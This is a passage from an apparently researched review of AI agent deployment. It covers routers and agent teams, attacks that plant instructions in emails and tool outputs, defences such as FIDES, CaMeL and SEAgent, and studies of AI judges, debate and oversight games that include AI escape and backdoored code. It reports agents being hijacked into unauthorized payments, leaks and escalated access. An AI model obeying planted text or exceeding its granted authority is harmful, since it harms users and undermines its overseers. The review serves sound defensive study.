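The learned stopping rule avoids estimating an answer's quality and comparing the estimate with a threshold. As with Chow's rule, an error in such an estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, so a more accurate estimate does not always give a better decision. Replacing the learned stopping rule with a quality estimate and a threshold lowered the average score from 68.8% to 67.7%, but also cut the cost by a quarter.

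The system was tested with thirteen models on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. When trained to ignore cost, it averaged 68.8%, compared with 67.8% for the best other router and 65.1% for GPT-5, the best single model, but it cost 44% more than always using GPT-5. A version trained to save money scored 67.3% and cost 32% less than GPT-5.

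These gains don't contradict the poor results of the four open-source routers, because Huang and colleagues gave their system much more to learn from. They trained it on 60% of the questions from each benchmark, tested it on another 30%, and labeled each question with its benchmark. This information helps a lot when models have different strengths. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 solved 16% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 36%, so a router that learns to send them all to Gemini gains 20 points over GPT-5 without judging any individual problem. RLCascadeRouter also scored 36%.

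Based on the published scores, choosing the best single model for each benchmark in hindsight would give an average of 69.1%, slightly more than RLCascadeRouter achieved. A company might therefore get much of the benefit from a list that names one model for each type of task. It would not get all of it, because RLCascadeRouter beat the best single model on short factual questions (58.4% against 54.0%) and on tau2-bench (73.8% against 69.0%). Choosing between models within a benchmark, or trying a second model, must have helped there.

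In the same experiment, HybridLLM, which chooses between a cheap model and GPT-5, barely routed tasks between them. It got the same score as GPT-5 on all ten benchmarks at almost the same cost. Training on relevant work evidently does not guarantee useful choices. What a router learns can also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues replaced the three models their router used most with three it had no results for, the router averaged 54.0%. Retraining it with the new models raised this to 60.6%.

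### When teams of agents help

Splitting a job among agents raises a different question from choosing a model, because the agents must share information as well as do the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
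- **Centralised:** an orchestrator divides the work among three sub-agents, checks what they return, and can run up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents discuss the task with one another over three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

The study, first released in December 2025 and since revised, covers 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a team could not score higher just by doing more work. The table shows average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

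| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Analyse companies | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench | Carry out office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work from a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

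Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus, with 35%, and on Workbench, with 66%. Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all benchmarks and teams, because large gains and losses cancelled out.

The Finance Agent benchmark suits teams of agents because its questions divide naturally into parts. One agent can read news about a merger while another searches official filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines the findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in sequence and may run out of budget before it has looked at everything.

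The results on PlanCraft were the opposite. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six pieces on the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned looking up the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and crafting to a third. The recipe takes one lookup and every agent can already see the inventory, so the team needed only the third agent. With a fixed budget, every message between agents also leaves less for the task. Across the study, centralised teams took an average of 28 turns, compared with 7 for a single agent.

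Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the last two benchmarks they added, this rule matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Workbench is an exception, because decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

The researchers call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. In their main analysis, chance alone would produce such a strong link between a high single-agent score and a smaller benefit from adding agents only 0.4% of the time. That figure rises to 10.5% when the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The stricter analysis still supports the finding that success is higher, with or without a team, on tasks that are easier for a single agent, but this does not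 show that teams stop helping.

Their formula for choosing an arrangement also works best on cases similar to those used to develop it. It selected the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations from the six benchmarks, compared with 20% for random choice. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it always selected a hybrid team, but each model did better in a centralised or decentralised one.

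A smaller experiment tested whether a team's stronger model should be the orchestrator or the sub-agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, a weak orchestrator with strong sub-agents beat a strong orchestrator with weak sub-agents by 2 to 5 points for all three companies' models. Each test had 100 tasks, so differences that small could be due to chance. The experiment also measured only task success, and an orchestrator that grants permissions must also judge which sub-agents should have them.

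### What the error-amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team gets 17 times as many tasks wrong as a single agent, because the single agents already failed 53% of the time.

The current version of the paper separates two measures. One is task-level amplification, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which the researchers put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply 1.18 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time, and 1.01 for centralised teams, which failed 53.7% of the time.

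The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are for trace-level amplification, a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimate from the text in the agents' logs. Decentralised teams score 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. What the 17.2 measures is unclear, because the paper also reports no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents never communicate. Trace-level amplification also had no statistically clear effect of its own on success once the analysis accounted for other team features, such as efficiency.

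There is better evidence that an orchestrator catches some mistakes. Agents working alone left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% in centralised teams. Contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9%. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) derives a theorem about error amplification from the way agents are connected, and describes its predictions as only qualitatively consistent with published benchmarks. Neither work gives a company reason to expect that adding an orchestrator will cut wrong results to a quarter. On average, centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents, because coordination overhead cancelled out the benefit of checking.

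### Routing by trust

A company may have reasons to avoid the most capable model. Suppose it runs a small model on its own computers and can also pay for a stronger one run by another firm. If a customer asks for a late refund because she was in hospital, the company may not want to send her name and medical details to the other firm, however well that firm's model handles refunds.

The simplest solution is a router that keeps any request containing private data on the local model. A more elaborate one, privacy-conscious delegation, uses the outside model without revealing who the customer is. The local model removes the private details and sends the outside model a general question, such as whether a 30-day return policy allows exceptions for illness. The local model then applies the answer to the customer's case.

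Both methods depend on the local model identifying what is private. Missing something private is a more serious mistake than keeping a harmless request local, because the company cannot take the data back once it has been sent. Removing too much can also make answers worse, since the outside model may need the missing detail. A useful test would therefore measure both how much private information gets out and how good the answers are, because a system that sends nothing would score perfectly on the first measure alone.

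The router and team experiments above do not measure how well routing protects private data. Kumar and Saminathan note that semantic routers such as vLLM's can also select a model according to privacy or safety, but they scored the routers on success, cost and speed. A router that protects data can score worse on those measures. Suppose a fifth of the tau2-bench sessions contained private data, were no harder than the rest, and had to stay with the cheap model, while the middle model handled the others. Average success would fall from 81.0% to 75.7%, and the benchmark score would not reflect that the private data had stayed inside the company.

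### What the benchmarks take for granted

All three experiments assume that the candidates are honest. A model may fail a task, but nobody has planted instructions to make it fail, and a separate grader decides whether it succeeded. In the refund system, a dishonest customer writes the text that a router would use to choose a model. If one of the models is easier to fool, the customer can try different wordings until the router picks that model. Even a router with an excellent benchmark score may have no defence against this.

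The graders also know the correct answers for most tasks. Huang and colleagues could train their router because they had a score for every model on every training question. A company rarely has such records, but it could build a small set by running several agents on a sample of old claims that staff have checked carefully.

Finally, the experiments don't measure the benefit of separating permissions. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools to isolate the effect of teamwork, and single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often, at 46.6% and 46.3%. But only a team would let the refund company keep the payment tool away from the agent that reads customers' emails. A company might reasonably choose a team for that reason, even if the team solved slightly fewer tasks.

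## Tests of permission systems under attack

Security tests, unlike the experiments on routers and teams, assume that someone is trying to mislead the agents. Researchers hide instructions in material an agent will read, look for permissions broader than a task needs, or have one agent ask another with more permissions to act for it, then count how often the harmful action succeeds. Several of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. Researchers run the tasks normally to see how many the agent completes, and again with planted instructions to see how often it carries out the attacker's goal instead.

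### Labels that follow the data

Permission tokens could not stop a false "verified" in a customer's email from reaching the payment agent. Information-flow control can stop this because it tracks where data came from. Software labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it, and anything derived from the data inherits both labels. If any input is untrusted, the result is also untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

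*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes two basic rules that code outside the model checks before each action. The first allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. The second allows sending data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

In the refund system, the customer's email is labeled untrusted because a stranger wrote it. The software can't detect which parts of its input a model used, so it treats all of them as used. The reading agent's summary is therefore untrusted too, including the word "verified". Once the orchestrator has read the summary, its request to the payment agent is also untrusted, and the rule blocks the $95 refund. Rewording the planted instruction would not help the attacker, because the decision depends only on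 the label. The rule on recipients would also stop an agent from emailing a customer's address to an outsider, because the address keeps its label as it passes between agents.

The payment rule would also block every honest refund, because every refund begins with an email. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to reduce this problem. It stores untrusted data in a variable, a named container that the planning model can refer to without seeing its contents. The model can then decide to send "the contents of variable 1" to a manager, and that decision remains trusted. If the planning model needs to know something about the contents, a second model with no tools can read them and answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A one-word answer leaves little room for a planted instruction, so a company may decide to let such answers influence actions.

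That exception needs care because restricting the form of an answer doesn't determine what its source has the authority to decide. Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of these designs. The refund company could safely use an email to answer "Is this customer asking for a refund?" But a "yes" to "Is this claim verified?" releases the money, so that answer has to come from the company's own records.

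### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against one type of planted instruction, chosen because it worked well on that model. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything directly. The table shows the number of successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the average share of tasks completed without an attack.

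| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent with rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules alone stopped every attack, even for the basic agent. FIDES recovered some of the work that the rules prevented, completing 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same rules. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points. FIDES with GPT-4o still completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. A simpler defence, which prompts the model at the start to discard any tools the task doesn't need, let 20 attacks through.

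The tasks most at risk of failing are those in which the next step depends on what untrusted text says. An agent can forward a summary of three emails without its planner reading them, but it can't read a bill and follow the payment instructions in it. Such tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures happened because the rules worked as intended, though a user who wanted the bill paid would still have to do it another way.

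Following the rules also does not guarantee a sound decision. One user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but the descriptions were hidden. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. No rule forbade this, and the task counted as a success.

### A planner that never reads the email

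A related design, CaMeL, separates planning from reading more strictly. The planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes the whole plan as a short program before any outside data arrives. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, a quarantined model with no tools extracts structured data from the untrusted text, such as client names from an email. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Because the plan is written before the untrusted text is read, planted text can change a value but can't add a step.

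An attack can succeed by changing only a value that an agent's plan uses. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access using an ID from a recent message, but an attacker substituted another ID. CaMeL ran the plan exactly as written and gave the attacker access. CaMeL can also apply rules meant to prevent this to the data used in each step, but someone has to write them.

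Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a different weakness when several agents work together. Each agent in their test used CaMeL, but the orchestrator could put untrusted text into its request to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent treated the request as if it came from a user. In one demonstration, a system asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants also emailed it to an outsider. The attack changed the plan of the agent that sent messages, but not the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent.

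The researchers prove that in any hierarchy where agents can pass results to one another and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Multi-CaMeL was tested by dividing AgentDojo's tools among sub-agents and running 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the test could not show any benefit for GPT-5.5.

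The drop in task success was clearer. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any rules on data, and without such rules multi-CaMeL would not stop the false "verified". Suppose the plan is to pay if the claim is verified and otherwise to ask a person. The email can't add a step, but it can determine which step the system takes. The researchers call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation. To prevent it, the company would need a rule that only its own records can verify a claim.

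### SEAgent's rules for paths

Ji and colleagues also built a defence, SEAgent, which graphs each run as it happens. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and arrows show where information has passed. Each tool is labelled in advance with attributes such as whether it reads or writes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output can be trusted. Each agent is labelled as trusted or untrusted. Rules use these labels to define forbidden paths. For example, one rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between.

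This rule is aimed at the confused deputy. In the researchers' example, a search agent from an outside supplier had no access to the front door, so it tried to get a smart-lock agent to open the door. SEAgent found the path between the two agents and blocked the action. The researchers tested no other agent-to-agent attacks because they found no large benchmark of them.

There is more data on attacks that use planted instructions. On AgentDojo, these attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent blocked no harmless tasks that used one or two tools and 5.1% (two tasks) of those that used three or more. Checking the rules took an average of 3 to 6 milliseconds, but turning on a module that carries information from one round of conversation to the next increased the time for single-tool tasks from 1.8 to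 5.8 seconds. With the module on, average correctness was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent.

The low false-positive rate may not hold for work like the refund company's. One of SEAgent's rules blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes once the agent has read unfiltered outside content. Every refund follows a customer's email, so this rule would block all refunds unless the company changed it to ask a person instead. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks have the same structure, but Ji and colleagues do not report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. They measured task success for teams of agents, but with the labels and rules switched off.

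Both false positives occurred after the agent consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling that tool as trusted, which would fix the two tasks, but the agent would then trust a source that anyone can edit. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, so it won't block an attack that the rule writers didn't anticipate.

### Two audits of existing frameworks

FIDES, multi-CaMeL and SEAgent are research systems. Most developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, and two audits examined what these provide by default.

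Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, are authorized. In a test using LangChain's default settings and a simulated payment system, a payout to an attacker's account went through. The frameworks leave it to developers to add a check on these values, though Stripe's access keys impose some broad limits.

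The missing check matters more when a company uses inexpensive models. In a separate test of 27 models by the same author, inexpensive models attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for flagship models. A router that sends routine refunds to the cheapest model may therefore send them to the one easiest to mislead.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asks whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. It evaluates three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the July 2026 authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) against eight requirements.

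| Requirement | The three frameworks | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person | No | Partly |
| Authority narrows at each handover | No | No |
| A stolen token is useless to a thief | No | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Unclear |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Unclear |
| Nobody can secretly alter the record of actions | No | Unclear |
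| Software outside the model decides what is allowed | No | Partly |

Three entries are unclear because the paper rates MCP differently in two places. The evidence also varies in strength, because the researchers ran only LangGraph, using a script in place of a live model, and judged the others by reading code or specifications. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills these gaps, and Mellafe Zuvic likewise proposes his own control. But the two audits agree about LangGraph, the framework they both cover. The frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems.

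Good rules in a specification help only if people follow them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered their tools without checking who was calling.

### Who writes the rules

All of these defences depend on labels or rules that someone has to get right. Costa and colleagues labelled AgentDojo's data by hand. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels for each tool, which people then corrected. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even when someone prepares the policy in advance, because whatever misleads the model could then change the policy. His method is safer in that respect, but the operator must list every permitted account and limit and keep the list current.

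A restriction can also be lost between the person who approves it and the software that enforces it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then gives the agent a general permission to send email. The mail service checks that permission properly and would also deliver the summary to Bob.

Even a carefully written rule may be unable to separate legitimate actions from harmful ones. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which may be routine cleanup or sabotage depending on who gave it and what the user wanted. A rule that ignores this context has to block some legitimate deletions or allow some harmful ones. Software could make these decisions more accurately if it could identify which input caused the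 model to act, but that information is hidden inside the model and existing methods only approximate it. FIDES treats everything the model read as having influenced it, which is one reason it blocks so much legitimate work.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows only whether a defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence, keep trying, and choose a different route. The route mattered when Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, for comparison. It stopped every attack on one benchmark when the planted instructions arrived through a tool's output, but when they arrived through a database that its central planner consulted, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm.

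Defences based on labels have an advantage here, because an attacker can't get past a label with more persuasive words. The attacker can instead look for a source wrongly marked as trusted, or for a harmful action that the rules permit. The FIDES experiment could not reveal wrongly trusted sources, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. Every attack therefore came from a correctly labelled source, which a company can't ensure because it doesn't know in advance where its attackers will write.

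Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score without protection may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, where participants could adjust their attempts, every model was vulnerable to some attacks.

Mellafe Zuvic ran a small test of his control, ScopeGate, against an adaptive attacker. ScopeGate compares each call with a list of permitted tools, accounts and amounts, and blocks anything not on it. The attacker was another model, which received the reason for each refusal. In 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorized attempts, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, 29 failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 10%. Before this trial, Mellafe Zuvic's own tests had found that an earlier version of ScopeGate let through a payment with a malformed amount.

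Researchers can measure the most damage a hijacked agent could do without guessing what attackers will try. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 cases of delegation in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could take all 8,100 when sub-agents shared one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average when each received a token limited to its own task. These figures depend on how the researchers set up the simulation, but a company can do the same calculation for its own agents. For instance, requiring a person's approval for payments beyond a daily total of $500 would cap what a hijacked payment agent could pay out without approval, however skilled the attacker is.

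## Experiments on AI systems checking other AI systems

A daily cap on payments limits how much the refund company can lose, but it doesn't help the company decide whether it owes a particular customer money. The company could have a second model check each decision before the payment goes out, but that helps only if the second model catches the first one's mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly on exam questions, puzzles and programming problems, where they know the right answers and can count the mistakes the checker misses. The experiments mostly test honest mistakes rather than attempts to deceive the checker.

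### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree often even if they have nothing in common. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. For two models that are right half the time, the same calculation gives 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look more alike than they are. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

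similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models that are each 90% accurate match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, where 0.82 is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 0.5 means they reach half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but changes what counts as agreement. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. The measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that split 51 to 49 between two answers in opposite directions count as almost the same. A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

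The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key. The researchers measured true accuracy by giving the same models the questions as a multiple-choice test. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice test, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored higher, with 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

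Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Part of this is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models and should score them highly. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and the effect of similarity was larger for small judges. Goel and colleagues note that this does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving it would require making a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

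These results suggest that using a different model to grade a model's work, as is usually advised, removes only part of the bias. The problem may also grow as models improve. When the researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure that leads to the same conclusion. It counts how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

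Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even when their companies and designs were different. A company can't always tell from public information which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

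To see how this affects judging, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many errors get through. If a judge is wrong on half of the questions that an agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will approve 30% of the agent's errors. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning might do better than one that only compares answers, but the judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment read written answers and still favoured similar models.

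Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact rates may have changed, but the trend they found gives no reason to expect newer models to err more independently.

### What a checker's accuracy can hide

A company choosing a checker may see only the checker's overall accuracy. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund claims and gets 100 wrong. The table shows three possible checkers.

| Checker | Right decisions approved (of 900) | Wrong decisions caught (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
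|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of the agent | 720 | 80 | 80% |
| Shares many of the agent's mistakes | 770 | 30 | 80% |
| Approves everything | 900 | 0 | 90% |

The first two checkers are equally accurate, but the one that shares the agent's mistakes misses 70% of the agent's errors, while the other misses 20%. Their accuracy is equal because the first approves more of the right decisions, which are nine times as common as wrong ones. The third checker is the most accurate but is useless. As the agent improves, there are fewer errors to catch, so a checker's overall accuracy depends even less on whether it catches them.

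Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it will judge, using questions with known answers. The expected-cost calculation uses these rates.

### Debate and consultancy

When the agent is much more capable than its checker, the checker may be unable to work out the answer. Researchers call the problem of supervising such an agent scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues proposed one approach, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so the judge only has to follow the argument. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and, in many versions, the judge can ask it questions.

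Debate experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the clearest gains came when the debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. The debaters quoted the relevant passages, and judges did better than with consultancy. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the story, so debate may have helped mainly by finding evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

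The comparison also depends on how researchers set up consultancy. In many of these experiments, they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In those cases, the judge heard a capable model defend a wrong answer unopposed, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant argued for the answer it had reached itself.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Some products do use simpler automatic reviewers.

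### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap widens. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*gap*/400)),

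where *gap* is the opponent's score in that game minus the overseer's. Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins once in eleven games.

Each model also has a general score from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. A gap in general score need not produce an equal gap in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how much a gain in general score improves a model as an overseer and as an opponent. They used these lines to estimate the success rate when the opponent's general score is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

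| Game | Overseer's task | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side defending the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate at this gap, 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. The debate therefore gives the judge almost no help at this gap.

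These rates already include help from intermediate models. The researchers considered chains in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one stronger still, and they chose the number of steps that worked best. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time give 64% overall. Adding a step makes the gaps between models smaller but adds another chance to fail.

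The percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines, and some of the underlying games measure more than oversight. In the programming game, an opponent also lost if its altered program failed ordinary tests. More capable opponents won more often because more of their programs worked, and the flaws in those programs were no harder to spot. The experiments are more useful for showing that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task. More capable debaters did not mislead judges more often, while more capable judges usually chose better. On one of the four sets of questions, neither role improved much.

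### One critic in place of a debate

Elasky and colleagues changed the format so that no model has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, run on the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

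The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The three refund checkers above would score 66%, 56% and 47%, so approving everything no longer earns a high score. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic raised the judge's score. The first three rows are programming problems and the last two are visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

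| Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right solutions as before. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail.

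Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests its claims. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions. The judges in those pairings also did much less of their own checking after seeing a critique, and cited the critic's opinion as evidence. This explanation is a hypothesis based on only five pairings, and the researchers can't fully separate the effect of these two conditions from that of the models' general ability.

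The later rounds, in which the proposer and critic answered each other, made no measurable difference. If that holds for other tasks, a company could get most of the benefit by running one critique of each decision.

### Letting the experts settle their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace competition between models with collaboration. Two capable models, called consultants, first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differ, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five rounds, a weak judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

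The test used 620 graduate-level questions that exactly one of the two consultants initially answered correctly. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows accuracy averaged over two pairs of consultants, two judges and three sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Both consultants argue separately | 57.0% |
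| Consultants resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Since one of the two answers was always right, picking one at random would score 50%, about the same as the judges did after a debate. Resolving the disagreement improved on that by 12.9 points but did slightly worse than taking the stronger consultant's first answer. In each pair, one consultant was stronger on all three sets of questions, so a company with a record of past results would know which one to follow.

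The judge also contributed very little. The consultants agreed at least 96% of the time, and in the cases the researchers counted, GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. In roughly a third of cases, the consultants must have agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did this so often that judges scored about 19 points higher when the two argued separately. The advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With two stronger judges, debate did better by about 3 points.

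The experiment left out questions on which both consultants started with the same wrong answer and so had no disagreement to resolve. Kim, Garg and colleagues found such cases to be common. A company that sends a claim for further review only when two models disagree would miss every error the models share.

### Checking an answer in small steps

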